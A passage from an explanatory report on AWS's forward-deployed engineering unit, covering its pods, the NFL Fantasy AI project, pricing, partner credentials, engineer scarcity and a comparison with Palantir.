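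Some investors have stakes in competing firms. Goldman Sachs is the only one to back both DeployCo and Ode. Apollo also invested in Ode, and one of its funds owns Trace3, which sells its own help with Claude (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*). If Ode and Trace3 bid for the same customer, Apollo stands to benefit whichever wins.

The table sets the three units side by side, leaving out the engineers whom OpenAI and Anthropic employ directly.

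| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic | Microsoft Frontier Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 11 May 2026 | 4 May 2026; named on 15 July | 2 July 2026 |
| Ownership | OpenAI holds a majority; outside investors hold the rest | Standalone company backed by Anthropic and investment firms | Division of Microsoft |
| Money | More than $4bn | About $1.5bn, including around $300m from Anthropic | $2.5bn, possibly from existing budgets |
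| Staff | About 150 from Tomoro; hundreds with Northslope | About 160 engineers in August 2026 | 6,000, including non-engineers |
| Main customers | Businesses that its partners own or advise, and others with complex operations | Mid-sized companies, starting with those its investors own | Large companies, such as Unilever and the London Stock Exchange Group |
| Typical project | Diagnostic, choice of a few workflows, then building and launch | Small team studies the work with staff, then builds a custom tool | Joint design, launch and continued revision; no standard length |
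| Models | OpenAI's | Anthropic's | Several developers' |
| Who bears the losses | Probably OpenAI, because of the guaranteed return | Probably its investors, including Anthropic | Microsoft |

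## How does the AWS unit work?

AWS kept its forward-deployed engineers in-house, in a business unit run by Francessca Vasquez, and many of them already worked at the company. In 2017 AWS set up a lab to help customers with machine learning. The lab grew into the Generative AI Innovation Center in 2023, and AWS is now folding the center's team into the new unit, Vasquez told Channel Dive. Taimur Rashid, a managing director in her organisation, said AWS had "already been doing this for the past three years" through the center (Haranas, 2026, *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead*).

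The unit is five months old, and AWS has described few of its projects in detail, so the center's work is the best guide to what a pod does.

### The Generative AI Innovation Center

Amazon founded the Generative AI Innovation Center in June 2023 with $100 million, to connect customers with its AI specialists, and added another $100 million in July 2025. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that by then the center was already embedding engineers, data scientists and strategists in customers' teams, often for projects of 45 days or less. AWS's web page *Generative AI Innovation Center* lists "forward deployment engineering" as one of three kinds of help, alongside advice and building custom systems.

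The center had worked with well over 1,000 customers by December 2025. GeekWire reported that Vasquez had aimed to get 80% of that year's projects into production, and AWS says 73% reached production.

The main changes in June 2026 were in scale and organisation. In a CNBC interview that Quartz quotes, Vasquez said AWS was "getting everybody together in one business unit". She also wants the engineers to take on larger problems. The center often built a system for one use, whereas the new unit is supposed to rebuild "a true business workflow end-to-end", as she told Dotson (2026) in *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption*.

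### Who works in a pod

Rashid says the unit combines scientists with software engineers who built AWS's own services. Brian Mitchell of AWS describes it as an extension of core engineering. AWS also has a consulting arm, Professional Services. Vasquez led both Professional Services and the center, according to Screaming in the Cloud's *Summer Replay* (2024). AWS's *Built from the inside out* describes how Professional Services has reorganised its work around AI agents, so a customer could be unsure whether to contact it or the new unit.

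AWS said it would fill the unit with outside hires and internal transfers. Amazon had cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs in the nine months before the launch, as Bensinger notes, and some of the transfers may be people who would otherwise have been laid off. AWS has not said how many staff come from each source, so its plan for "thousands" of employees is hard to interpret. A scientist who transfers from the Innovation Center increases the unit's headcount but not the total number of AWS employees helping customers.

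AWS will send engineers to customers in pods of five to six, according to Channel Dive and CIO Dive, which both interviewed Vasquez. Some pods will also include engineers from AWS partners, since Vasquez expects most customers to want a mixed team. Bensinger wrote that AWS would send "five to six pods of engineers", but this is almost certainly a slip, because six pods of six people would make 36 engineers and AWS was starting with hundreds.

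According to Amazon's job advertisements, an engineer writes production code, takes responsibility for the result and passes lessons back to the teams that build AWS's services. Engineers travel 30% to 50% of the time, according to one advertisement. A 45-day project has about 32 working days, so an engineer might spend 10 to 16 of them away from home and work remotely for the rest, unless the customer is nearby. A pod's manager leads 5 to 15 engineers, sometimes for several customers at once, and travels up to a quarter of the time. One of the advertisements for a manager required US citizenship and an active top-secret clearance with a polygraph test, so AWS evidently plans to send some pods to intelligence or defence customers.

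### Choosing the problem

Under a method AWS calls "AI 45", a team has 45 minutes to reach an idea, 45 hours to build a prototype and 45 days for the whole engagement, with adjustments for harder or easier projects. A team can think of an agent in 45 minutes, but it can seldom find out in that time whether the customer's departments want the same one.

The Innovation Center spent longer on this. *Amazon's AWS launched a gen AI innovation lab for customers* (Kell, 2025) describes a workshop of several hours with the customer's business leaders, its technologists and the people who manage its data. At some customers, the three groups had never met to discuss the project. Sri Elaprolu, the center's director, said the business side often wanted something the technology couldn't yet do, or the technologists wanted to experiment with something the business didn't care about. Once the groups agreed,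 the center checked that the data was good enough and that the team could access it. It then worked out with the customer what return to expect and by when, and planned how to persuade employees to use the result.

A large customer may have many ideas for agents. Cox Automotive considered more than 57 and had put 20 into full production by December 2025. In the summer of 2025, about 100 people from Cox and AWS worked together at Cox's office in six teams, each on a new concept.

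AWS has explained its project for the National Football League (NFL) more fully than any other customer's. When AWS launched the unit, the league's chief information officer, Gary Brantley, credited it with helping to build two products, NFL Fantasy AI and NFL IQ. Both are older than the unit. The NFL built Fantasy AI with the Innovation Center, according to the league's launch notice, and AWS News' *Inside NFL IQ* (2026) described NFL IQ on 3 March, almost four months before AWS announced the unit. The projects are still useful examples of the method because the center's team is joining the unit.

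In fantasy football, people pick a team of real players and score points based on how those players perform each week. The NFL wanted an assistant that could answer questions such as which quarterback to play on Sunday. Mike Band, who manages research at Next Gen Stats, the league's player-tracking group, said that when AWS approached the league in June 2025, the league had "no formal design, no requirements, just an idea". The season was two months away. Band and two AWS staff, Michael Butler and Henry Wang, described the project at an AWS conference that December. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025 -NFL Fantasy AI* contains a transcript of their talk.

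The team first agreed that the NFL's analysts had to find the advice sensible, that the assistant had to start answering within five seconds and finish within thirty, and that it could discuss only fantasy football. The NFL was especially worried about people using it for betting, since a fan who lost money on its advice might blame the league. To finish the project on time, the team left out useful features such as a conversation history and a connection to the user's own fantasy league.

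### Teaching the agent what the data means

The NFL had hundreds of data fields whose names meant little to an outsider. A snap, for example, is the start of a play, but a field about snaps could hold a count, a percentage or a player's share of the team's total. An agent that confused them could give a fluent but wrong answer.

Butler's team began by asking the league's analysts how they broke down a question and which figures they used for it. From this they built a "semantic stats dictionary". To write the entries, they gave a language model the bare field names, asked it what each one meant and how it would use it, and had a larger model grade the answers. They repeated this until the model could use the dictionary reliably. For each question, the assistant then received only the relevant entries, which cut the text it had to process at the start by 70% and saved time and money.

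The semantic layer that pods now install does a similar job for a whole company. It connects to the company's databases and documents and produces a knowledge graph, a network of the things the business deals with and the relations between them. AWS's product for this is AWS Context. *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent* (Shimmin, 2026) gives the example of a customer's record in one database, their transactions in another and their contract in a PDF. AWS Context works out how these are related, so an agent can look this up instead of guessing.

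Software can't always settle what a term means. A company's sales and accounting departments may define "net revenue" differently, each possibly for good reasons. A companion tool, the Context Ontology Accelerator, finds such contradictions and refers them to the customer's experts, who have to choose a definition before agents can rely on it. The graph also has access rules, so an agent acting for a junior employee should not be able to see the directors' salaries.

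AWS places the graph in the customer's own AWS account, so it stays when the pod leaves. AWS saves key parts of the graph to the customer's storage in Apache Iceberg, an open format that other companies' software can read, according to Enterprise AI World's *AWS Context Streamlines Intelligence for AI Agents*. Amazon argues that expertise normally leaves with the consultant who acquired it, and that a graph keeps it in the customer's systems. This is partly true, since the graph can record that a field holds a player's share of the snaps, but somebody at the NFL still has to notice when the statisticians change how they calculate that share.

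Mitchell told Constellation Research that AWS plans to install a semantic layer in "probably almost all" engagements. But AWS Context was still in preview in August 2026, with full release planned for late in the year, so the early pods had to use unfinished software or build much of the layer by hand.

The graph is also supposed to improve by learning from how agents use it. An analyst interviewed by TechTarget pointed out that agents make mistakes, which the graph could learn and spread without anyone noticing. If one agent mistook a count of snaps for a percentage and the graph recorded this as correct, every later agent would repeat the error. AWS can reduce the risk by having people approve changes, but that slows the process somewhat.

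### Building with agents

Pods build with AI agents, under a procedure that Amazon calls the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle, or AI-DLC. In each phase, the AI writes a plan, asks the team questions about it and carries it out only after people have approved it. AWS's *AI-Driven Development Life Cycle* divides a project into three phases:

- **Inception.** The AI turns a business goal into detailed requirements. The whole team goes through its questions and proposals together, in a session called "mob elaboration".
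- **Construction.** The AI proposes a design, code and tests, and the team makes the technical decisions as they come up.
- **Operations.** The AI manages the release and the computers the system runs on, under the team's supervision.

Programmers often plan their work in "sprints" of a few weeks. The AI-DLC replaces these with "bolts" of hours or days. The AI saves its plans and the team's decisions with the code, so that the next session can start from them. Having everyone in the room matters more when an agent can finish a feature in the time it used to take to arrange a meeting about it. Customers can try any of this without a pod, since AWS has released its AI-DLC workflows as open source (*Open-Sourcing Adaptive Workflows for AI-Driven Development Life Cycle (AI-DLC)*).

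The evidence that this way of working is fast comes from Amazon's own teams. In AWS's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (2026), vice president Swami Sivasubramanian describes six senior engineers who rebuilt the core of Bedrock, the service through which AWS rents out AI models. Amazon had estimated that the job would take 30 developers 12 to 18 months, or at least 360 developer-months. The six engineers finished in 76 days, or about 15 developer-months. Even if the original estimate was much too high, they saved a great deal of work.

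Another comparison covered over 50 Amazon teams doing their usual work. The median team released 4.5 times as many features, and the 25 teams that changed their working practices did better than those that only added AI tools. Sivasubramanian does not say whether these teams volunteered. If they did, they may have been more capable or enthusiastic to begin with.

A pod may not gain as much, because Amazon's engineers were working on systems they already knew. Sivasubramanian also warns teams to expect their first two weeks to feel slower while they prepare their code and documents for the agents. Two weeks is nearly a third of a 45-day engagement. At Prime Video, Amazon's film and television service, six engineers got a lot done in a ten-day sprint, but only after a colleague had spent three weeks dividing the work into well-defined tasks. Pods arrive trained in the method, which should save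 some of this time, but they still have to learn the customer's business.

Butler and Wang did not describe using the full AI-DLC for the NFL, but they relied heavily on AI to learn unfamiliar software and write tests. They spent much of their time getting the agent to behave sensibly. They had first given it a separate tool for each kind of question, and it called dozens of them, collecting a little information each time. They replaced these with fewer, broader tools so that it could retrieve everything it needed at once.

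They also read the agent's steps on hundreds of questions from the league's analysts. One analyst asked for the best wide receiver to pick up for week 10. The answer was good and passed every test, but producing it took 1.3 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The team had told the agent to be thorough, so it had looked up statistics, background and projections for every receiver in the league, while a fantasy football player would consider perhaps ten. Checking only the answers would have missed this problem, and the NFL might have discovered it from its bill. The engineers limited how much data the agent could fetch.

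On Sundays, many fans ask questions at about the same time, and the team could not be sure the main model would handle the load. They set up a second model to take over whenever the main one lacked the capacity for a request. Butler admitted that engineers usually avoid this arrangement because nobody can tell in advance which model will answer. Like Palantir's Deltas, the team accepted a shortcut that would need fixing later, and Butler expected to remove the second model once the NFL knew how much capacity it needed.

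The NFL was an unusually convenient customer because its statistics were already accurate and available through APIs, and AWS had worked with the league on Next Gen Stats since 2017. A pod at an airline would probably spend much of its first month obtaining and cleaning the airline's data.

### Handing over

During an engagement, the customer's engineers are supposed to move from observers to co-builders to operators. Amazon names these stages but gives no test for moving between them. On a project like Fantasy AI, an observer might watch the pod write the dictionary, a co-builder might add entries for injury reports, and an operator would have to work out, without help from AWS, why the assistant had slowed down on a Sunday afternoon.

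NFL IQ, the league's other product, shows what co-building can look like. It answers fans' questions about the off-season, when teams sign players and draft new ones from college football. The league's analysts built its assistant in Amazon Quick, an AWS program for analysing data. In AWS's *How NFL Next Gen Stats Built the NFL IQ AI Assistant*, Keegan Abdoo of Next Gen Stats says they added one data source at a time and checked that each improved the answers. They found that the assistant needed the definitions of the statistics as much as the numbers, which Butler's team had also learned.

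At the end, the customer keeps the working system, the knowledge graph, design documents, and runbooks, which are instructions for running the system and handling faults. It should also have some trained employees who can teach their colleagues. The agents also remain, and Vasquez told CIO Dive that they are meant to support the customer's work in the long term.

Mitchell expects AWS's engineers to stay involved with customers and take on further uses. This fits the promise of self-sufficiency if the customer runs the first system while the pod builds a second. But as a customer's engineers improve, the customer has less reason to ask AWS to build the next system. Losing that work would hurt Vasquez's unit less than it would hurt a consultancy, because AWS still sells the computing.

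### Days, 45 days or 90?

Amazon's launch statement promised to cut deployments "from months to days". On its own figures, the time has hardly changed since 2023.

| Date | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Innovation Center projects, from start to production | Six to eight weeks (42–56 days), sometimes longer |
| Summer 2025 | NFL Fantasy AI, from idea to launch | Eight weeks (56 days) |
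| December 2025 | The center's fastest projects | 45 days |
| June 2026 | A pod's period with a customer | About 45 days |
| November 2026 | Expected time for an engagement to reach production | 45–90 days |

The last figure comes from Julia Chen, an AWS vice president, and covers engagements by both AWS and its partners (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production*). It is the most useful of these figures for a customer making plans because it is a range and refers to systems in production. If it is right, some projects will need two of the 45-day periods that Vasquez described. "Days" fairly describes the time needed for a prototype, or for single steps that agents have made faster.

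Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology, a large AWS partner, thinks 45 to 90 days is possible because customers have already decided where the system will run and which model it will use before they bring in these engineers. If a company spends four months on those decisions, the whole project would take six months or more.

If a pod now rebuilds a whole workflow in the same 45 days the center once needed for a single assistant, it is working much faster. AWS has not published a comparison of the two kinds of project.

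### What the customer pays, and what the $1 billion buys

AWS charges a fixed price based on outcomes instead of billing by the hour. Suppose six engineers work eight hours a day for the 32 working days of an engagement. At an invented rate of $250 an hour, the bill would be $384,000. If agents halved the time the work takes, a consultancy that bills by the hour would earn $192,000, so it has little reason to work faster. At a fixed price of $384,000, AWS would keep the saving, but it would also bear the extra cost if the project took twice as long.

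A fixed price makes the definition of the outcome very important. Both sides can check whether the league's analysts approve 90% of an assistant's answers, a level Fantasy AI reached. Gaining subscribers is closer to what the NFL wants, but it depends on the football, the subscription price and much else that AWS can't control. Amazon talks about "shared goals and business results" without saying which kind of outcome sets the price. When reporters asked Vasquez how she would measure the unit's success, she mentioned how quickly customers build products and learn skills, which suggests that AWS is more comfortable being judged on delivery than on business results.

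Some AWS partners charge in other ways. Clearscale provides a lead forward-deployed engineer for a flat monthly fee. The customer knows what each month will cost but bears the risk that the work takes longer than expected.

Besides engineers, the $1 billion pays for market development funds, which a vendor typically gives its partners to help them find and win customers, and for cash and credits, which make it cheaper for a customer to start. Some of it also goes to partners, whose engineers do some of the work, and to their training.

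AWS has not said how the $1 billion will be split or how long it should last. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, as assumed earlier, the money would pay 500 engineers for five years or 2,500 for one, with nothing left for anything else. AWS could therefore fund a unit of hundreds of engineers for several years. A unit of thousands would soon need more money or substantial fees from customers, which is consistent with AWS's description of the $1 billion as an initial sum.

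### Robots and other machines

At its annual re:Invent conference, which began at the end of November 2026, AWS introduced a credential for partners that do this kind of work. It also described a team within the unit that works on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other devices. Alla Simoneau, who leads the team, calls it an "extended bench" for the customer's scientists and engineers. *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the two groups work side by side for about 45 days, often in the customer's laboratory.

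The team divides the computing between the machine and the cloud. A warehouse robot that is about to drop a box can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so a small model on the robot makes the immediate decisions. When the robot encounters something unusual, such as a box that has burst open, it sends data about it to the cloud, where engineers can use it to retrain the model. AWS benefits commercially because the robot keeps using the AWS cloud after the engineers leave.

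Robots are harder to test than the NFL's fantasy football assistant. An engineer can run the assistant on hundreds of old questions in an afternoon, and a bad answer does no damage. Simulation helps with robots, but somebody eventually has to try the real machine, with its worn parts and people walking past it. Simoneau said the aim of the 45 days was to turn a solution into "something that can move into the real world". This is a more modest goal than having it in production, and probably more realistic. She was speaking to theCUBE, a broadcaster that AWS pays as a media partner for the event, and Stevens's report of the interview does not name a customer whose robots the team has put into use.

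## Can the model grow to thousands of engineers?

A pod that spends 45 days with each customer, with no gaps between customers, can serve about eight a year. At that rate, a thousand engineers in pods of six could serve about 1,350 customers a year, a small fraction of the companies that use AWS. To reach many more, AWS has to find more engineers or have each one serve more customers.

These engineers are hard to find because few people are good at both coding and working with customers. The engineer who codes the building-supplies company's invoice agent also has to notice that the clerk knows something the written policy leaves out, then persuade the head of accounts to let the agent make payments. Jeff Darnton, an executive at the data company Harper, told LeadDev that good FDEs stand out most for their ability to talk to customers.

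### How scarce are these engineers?

Demand has jumped. In *Inside the AI Revolution*, LinkUp, which tracks job listings, counted those that mention a forward-deployed engineer or architect in the title or description. Fore used figures from Lightcast, a labour-market data firm, and LeadDev from the job site Indeed. IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) gives Indeed's numbers for India.

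| Source | Periods compared | Growth in postings |
|---|---|---|
| LinkUp | 2022–23 and early 2026 | From about 300 to over 5,000 |
| Fore (Lightcast) | January–August 2025 and 2026 | More than 11 times |
| LeadDev (Indeed) | April 2025 and April 2026 | About 8 times |
| IANS (Indeed, India) | June 2025 and June 2026 | 19 times |
| IANS (Indeed, India) | August 2025 and August 2026 | More than 6 times |

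The growth looks dramatic partly because it started from almost nothing. LinkUp's 5,000 listings are less than 0.1% of all active listings in the United States. Its count also includes ads that only mention FDEs, such as one for a product manager who will work with them, and some employers have renamed existing jobs. Even so, AWS wants "thousands" of people for its own unit, a number comparable to LinkUp's entire count.

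FDEs are also expensive. Their median advertised salary was more than $188,000 in Lightcast's data, against roughly $145,000 for ordinary software engineers, and their average base salary on Indeed was $171,911. Scarcity probably explains only part of the 30% premium in Lightcast's figures. LinkUp notes that these jobs call for senior engineers, who would earn more than the median in any software job.

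According to the best-known estimate of supply, only about 2,000 engineers in the United States are really qualified. The estimate comes from *Study*, a press release by the executive search firm Christian & Timbers. Between January and June 2026, the firm's researchers identified more than 17,000 FDEs through LinkedIn, professional networks, direct outreach and records of past deployments. They then estimated how many were "elite", meaning that they had repeatedly put AI into production inside companies and produced measurable business results. Two methods, one of which included an analysis of more than 300 engineers, both gave about 2,000.

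That is about 12% of the total, or 35 engineers in a sample of 300. Even if the firm picked the 300 at random, the true number could easily be anywhere from 1,400 to 2,700. The definition is a bigger problem, because most of these jobs are new and most of the people in them have not had time to succeed repeatedly. Findem, which sells data on job candidates, found that 24% of American FDEs had been with their employer for less than six months. An excellent engineer who started in March would not count as elite. The figure measures experience more than ability, and it should rise as people finish projects. Christian & Timbers also recruits elite FDEs for its clients, so it benefits if companies believe such engineers are rare.

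Even the total of 17,000 is doubtful. Findem says that Palantir employs half of all FDEs in the United States, which would be 8,500 people, but Palantir had only 3,936 employees at the end of 2024, according to its annual report. Findem must be counting a much smaller group, perhaps only people with the exact job title.

In Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026), JC Christian, the search firm's president, says companies should hire junior engineers to work under the elite ones. If the 2,000 figure is right and each of those engineers led a team of six, including themselves, they could supervise 10,000 others. That would be enough for AWS, but AWS has to share the 2,000 with Palantir, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. Christian & Timbers expects the new units at the large AI companies and elsewhere to need another 8,500 to 10,000 people.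 OpenAI has bought whole firms to get their engineers, but that doesn't increase the total supply.

Training junior engineers increases the supply, and there should be plenty of candidates. According to LinkUp, entry-level job listings of all kinds have fallen by about 70% from their 2022 peak. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that technology consultancies have long hired new graduates as consultants, partly because experienced engineers find the jobs unattractive. But training takes time, since a graduate who has never dealt with a hostile database owner needs to watch someone else do it first.

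### Training partners' engineers

AWS doesn't have to employ all these people itself. When it launched the unit, pods had either only AWS engineers or a mix of AWS and partner engineers. Vasquez told Channel Dive that she could imagine partners leading projects, but said "I don't think we're fully there yet". AWS has since introduced partner-led projects. Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* describes dedicated teams at leading consulting partners that hold AWS credentials and deliver working systems to customers.

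The credentials date from October. AWS offers three, each at a basic level ("Validated") and a higher one ("Advanced"), according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ $1B FDE Push*. They divide up the technical work on an agent:

- **Ground** covers the customer's data, systems and business context. For the invoice agent, this would include recording that one timber supplier never gives an order number.
- **Orchestrate** covers the agent's tools, its identity and its recovery from faults. An engineer might have to make sure that the agent doesn't pay an invoice twice if the accounts system fails halfway through.
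- **Prove** covers evaluation, monitoring, security and human control, such as the test on 200 old invoices and a limit above which a person must approve the payment.

Engineers earn the credentials by doing practical tasks in an AWS test environment, which is better evidence of ability than a multiple-choice exam. AWS says it holds its own FDE teams to the same standard. But none of the three credentials seems to test whether an engineer can get a reluctant clerk to talk. They should help customers avoid incompetent programmers more than they help them find engineers with the customer skills that Darnton considers most important.

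Haranas describes the FDE Competency, a credential for whole firms that AWS added at the end of November. To apply, a firm must already be in one of the upper tiers of AWS's partner programme, Advanced or Premier, and hold AWS's separate competencies in AI and data. It also needs a dedicated FDE practice with credentialed engineers, a record of AWS projects with customers, and a repeatable delivery method.

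AWS also expects the partner to build a harness on every project it leads and to own that harness permanently. Julia Chen of AWS said it should contain models of the industry's objects and rules, evaluation methods, connectors that let agents use other software, tools for running agents, and graphs of business context. Ownership gives the partner a reason to build the harness well, because if it belonged to AWS, the partner would be equipping a company that also sells the same service.

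World Wide Technology (WWT), a partner with $20 billion in annual revenue, plans to apply for the Competency. Joshua Bushman, one of its directors, gave two reasons: the Competency "unlocks funding mechanisms", and AWS will bring qualified partners into projects it leads. He did not mention a need to learn the method, and WWT was already building its own Forward Deployed Unit, so for WWT the Competency is mainly a way to get money and customers.

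Jay Modh, chief executive of Intuitive.AI, a partner in New Jersey, told Haranas that his firm had deployed about 42 FDEs in one month on very large projects for Fortune 100 companies. That is enough for seven pods. Recruiting and training 42 engineers in a month would be very hard, so most of them probably already worked for Intuitive.AI, under this title or another. If a hundred partners did the same, AWS would have 4,200 engineers without hiring anyone, but you could tell little from that total about how many could run a project alone.

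The partners' incentives are also a problem. Chen told Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026*, that in 2027 AWS will begin to base partner incentive payments on the AWS revenue it can trace to each partner. If this applies to FDE projects, a partner will earn more when its agents use more computing. The engineers saved the NFL money when they stopped its assistant from reading about every receiver in the league. A partner that did the same would receive a smaller incentive payment, though the savings might help it keep the customer.

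### Reusing tools and adding agents

AWS also wants each engineer to serve more customers. In its job advertisement, it asks FDEs to create "reusable architectures, patterns, and engineering mechanisms" for their colleagues, and the partners' harnesses have the same purpose. A connector to a common accounting program should work for the next customer that uses it, but work on the timber supplier's missing order numbers is of no use to other customers.

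Partners are also supposed to build agents that do some of their engineers' work. Chen's examples are an agent that proposes design decisions during a project and a software layer that automatically applies the customer's rules to other agents. AWS's own pods already work with agents.

To illustrate how much these two measures could help, suppose a 45-day engagement has 32 working days. The pod spends 12 on connectors and general tools, 12 on code that only this customer needs, and 8 working with people to agree on the problem, get access to data and settle disputed cases. These numbers are invented, and the real split will vary a great deal.

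| | General tools | Customer's own code | Time with people | Total days | Customers per pod per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse or agents | 12 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Reuse halves the work on general tools | 6 | 12 | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Agents also halve all the coding | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 | 15 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

Reuse alone helps modestly, because it affects only one part of the job. Agents help more, but the time spent with people soon becomes the main limit. If an airline takes a month to grant access to its maintenance records, faster coding would hardly matter. The 45 days presumably already include some of the gain from agents, since AWS set that period for pods that use them.

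The partners' separate harnesses limit reuse further. If forty partners each own one, forty teams may each write a connector to the same accounting program. Customers may also object to some kinds of reuse. An insurer will object if a competitor gets its rules for detecting fraud, though not if the competitor gets the same connector.

Agents may help more by changing who can do the job. If agents write most of the code, a pod could have fewer strong programmers and more people who know the customer's industry. Giancarlo Hirsch, a technology recruiter, told LeadDev that deep knowledge of an industry is already what employers want most. Someone who has spent ten years processing insurance claims could then become useful in a pod much sooner. AWS has not announced smaller pods or a different mix of staff, so it may not yet trust agents enough to make those changes.

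### Is AWS an ally of its partners or a competitor?

AWS now sells a service that many of its partners also sell, but the partners who have spoken publicly are mostly pleased. Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of the partner BizCloud Experts, told Haranas (2026), in *AWS' Forward Deployed Engineers Is A 'Force Multiplier For Partners'*, that the new unit was "not a competitor". He thinks AWS's engineers will quickly find out what works for a customer, and someone else will then have to install it across the whole organisation. BizCloud expects to win business because AWS brings partners into its conversations with customers. Noorizadeh worked at AWS for four years before joining BizCloud in April, and a partner that depends on AWS for introductions has little to gain by criticising it.

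His argument is reasonable while engineers are scarce. Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner organisation, says there is "absolutely more demand than supply at the moment". A partner loses little when AWS takes a customer the partner had no engineers to serve. But AWS and its partners also compete for staff, and a regional firm will struggle to match Amazon's pay.

Competition for customers could become more serious later because AWS can afford to charge less than its partners. If a pod costs $296,000 for 45 days, as in the earlier example, AWS could charge $150,000 and recover the rest by selling computing. A partner with the same costs would lose $146,000 unless AWS made up the difference, so the funding that attracted WWT is very important. AWS also promises to leave customers able to run their systems themselves, which many partners make their living doing for them.

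Small partners have the most to worry about. The Competency excludes lower-tier firms, and Channel Dive found it unclear whether AWS would build its programme with regional firms or without them.

The large consultancies are safer from AWS itself. Channel Dive cites a forecast from the research firm Omdia that more than $1 trillion will pass through the systems integrator market in 2026, about a thousand times what AWS has committed. AWS is also courting McKinsey, Bain and BCG through a separate, invitation-only programme. Forrester argues in *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* that technology vendors can supply hundreds of embedded engineers, but only the global integrators can supply thousands. Accenture has started an FDE practice for Microsoft's products, and Cognizant's new unit aims for 5,000 certified engineers.

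AWS's pricing is the greater threat to consultancies. If customers get used to a fixed price for a working system in 45 days, they will be less willing to pay for 30 consultants for a year. A consultancy can match the offer by using agents and smaller teams, but it then needs much more work to keep its existing staff busy. Forrester doubts whether integrators can supply forward-deployed engineers in large numbers without returning to their old kind of project.

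### Will customers still need them in a few years?

Training thousands of engineers would be a poor investment if the job soon disappeared. Forrester expects customers' own staff to take over from vendors' engineers. It cites Uber, which sent 30 of its most AI-skilled engineers into its finance, legal and human resources departments. Over two months, they worked in 16 teams, spending two weeks at a time watching how people worked. A financial report that used to take two days now takes ten minutes, and dividing capital among 150 cities takes 30 minutes instead of 15 hours.

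Uber is an unusually favourable case because, as a software company, it could find 30 such people among its own staff, which a regional hospital could not do. There is also no reason in this example to think the work itself will disappear, since Uber's engineers did much the same thing as an AWS pod, but for a different employer.

Better models could remove more of the work. A good model can probably already compare its decisions on the old invoices with the clerk's, send her questions and add her answers to its instructions. Chris Slovak of Unframe, which sells a platform for delivering AI, told LeadDev that it seemed odd to add "expensive, hard-to-find humans to replace humans". He expects standard software to solve most integration problems and customers to handle the rest. That would benefit Unframe, but he has a point about routine integration.

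The opposing argument is that companies will move on to harder problems. Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, said at re:Invent that customers who had pushed agents into their existing processes had seen only modest results. She wants them to redesign those processes from scratch and sees "huge demand" for partners to help (Millward, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026*). A better model does less to speed up redesign, because it involves deciding whose job changes and who is responsible for mistakes. Stevens describes another kind of harder work, on robots, which AWS engineers now do in customers' laboratories.

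Companies could also buy more integration if it were cheaper. Suppose an agent would save a company $200,000 a year in one process and $20,000 a year in each of fifty others. If installing an agent costs $300,000, only the first process is worth automating. At $30,000 each, all fifty-one are, and the company spends $1.53 million instead of $300,000. But the price could fall that far only if each agent needed very little of an engineer's time, so spending on integration might rise fivefold without creating more jobs for FDEs.

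Palantir's history fits a middle position, since the role survived but the company needed far fewer of these engineers for each dollar of revenue. Palantir automated much of what its Deltas did by hand, and it still had about four dozen forward-deployed jobs open in September 2026, according to Fore. The job advertisements don't show how long the current boom will last. IANS reports that demand in India eased after June, but part of the drop in the growth rate may reflect a higher number of postings in August 2025.

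Large companies will probably do much more of this work themselves within a few years, as Uber already does, while smaller ones keep hiring outsiders for it. AWS has some protection if demand falls sooner than it expects. It can move its own engineers back to building AWS services, where many of them came from, and its partners will employ the engineers they have trained.

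## What did AWS take from Palantir, and what did it change?

Journalists treated the AWS unit as a copy of Palantir's from the day it launched. Constantin wrote that AWS was copying "a playbook that Palantir built", and Miami Herald's *Amazon launches $1B Forward Deployed Engineering unit* described Amazon as taking the model to "run it at cloud scale". AWS describes the unit's origins differently. Amazon's launch statement did not mention Palantir. Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner organisation, told Haranas in October that "we didn't come up with this from scratch", crediting AWS's own Generative AI Innovation Center. In CBINEWS's *最近流行的前向部署工程师到底是怎样一种存在？* (2026), an interview published eight days before the launch, Taimur Rashid of AWS said the idea was much older than generative AI, because companies had already needed such teams when they adopted machine learning and cloud computing.

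The job title is the one clear borrowing. Palantir was using it by 2011, though AWS may have adopted it indirectly, since OpenAI and many start-ups were advertising for forward-deployed engineers well before June 2026. AWS's use of the word "ontology" is weaker evidence of borrowing, because computer scientists were already using it for formal models of this kind in the early 1990s.

The other similarities could have more than one origin. First Round Review's *So you want to hire a forward deployed engineer* credits the former heads of Looker, a data-analysis company, with building their own "proto-FDE" team. AWS had a chance to study Palantir, because it sells Palantir's software in its online marketplace, where the *Palantir Platform* listing describes the product as "Deployed on AWS". But there seems to be no public record that AWS modelled its unit on Palantir's.

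### Nine features compared

The table compares what the two companies do, whatever AWS's inspiration was.

| Feature | Palantir | AWS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on site | Three or four days a week in 2015; about a quarter of the time now | On site, remote or mixed, as the customer prefers | Altered |
| Production code | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Responsibility for outcomes | Engineers had to solve the customer's problem | Engineers "own outcomes"; the price depends on an agreed outcome | Kept, at least on paper |
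| Echo role | A separate job, beside the engineers | Split between AWS strategists and partners | Altered |
| Length of stay | Months, sometimes a year or more | About 45 days, with further periods possible | Altered |
| Pricing | Cheap or free pilot, then a software contract | Fixed price for the project, then charges for computing | Altered |
| Shared data model | Ontology inside Palantir's software | Semantic layer in the customer's AWS account | Altered |
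| Return of field work to the product | Produced much of Foundry | Promised, with no public example yet | Unknown |
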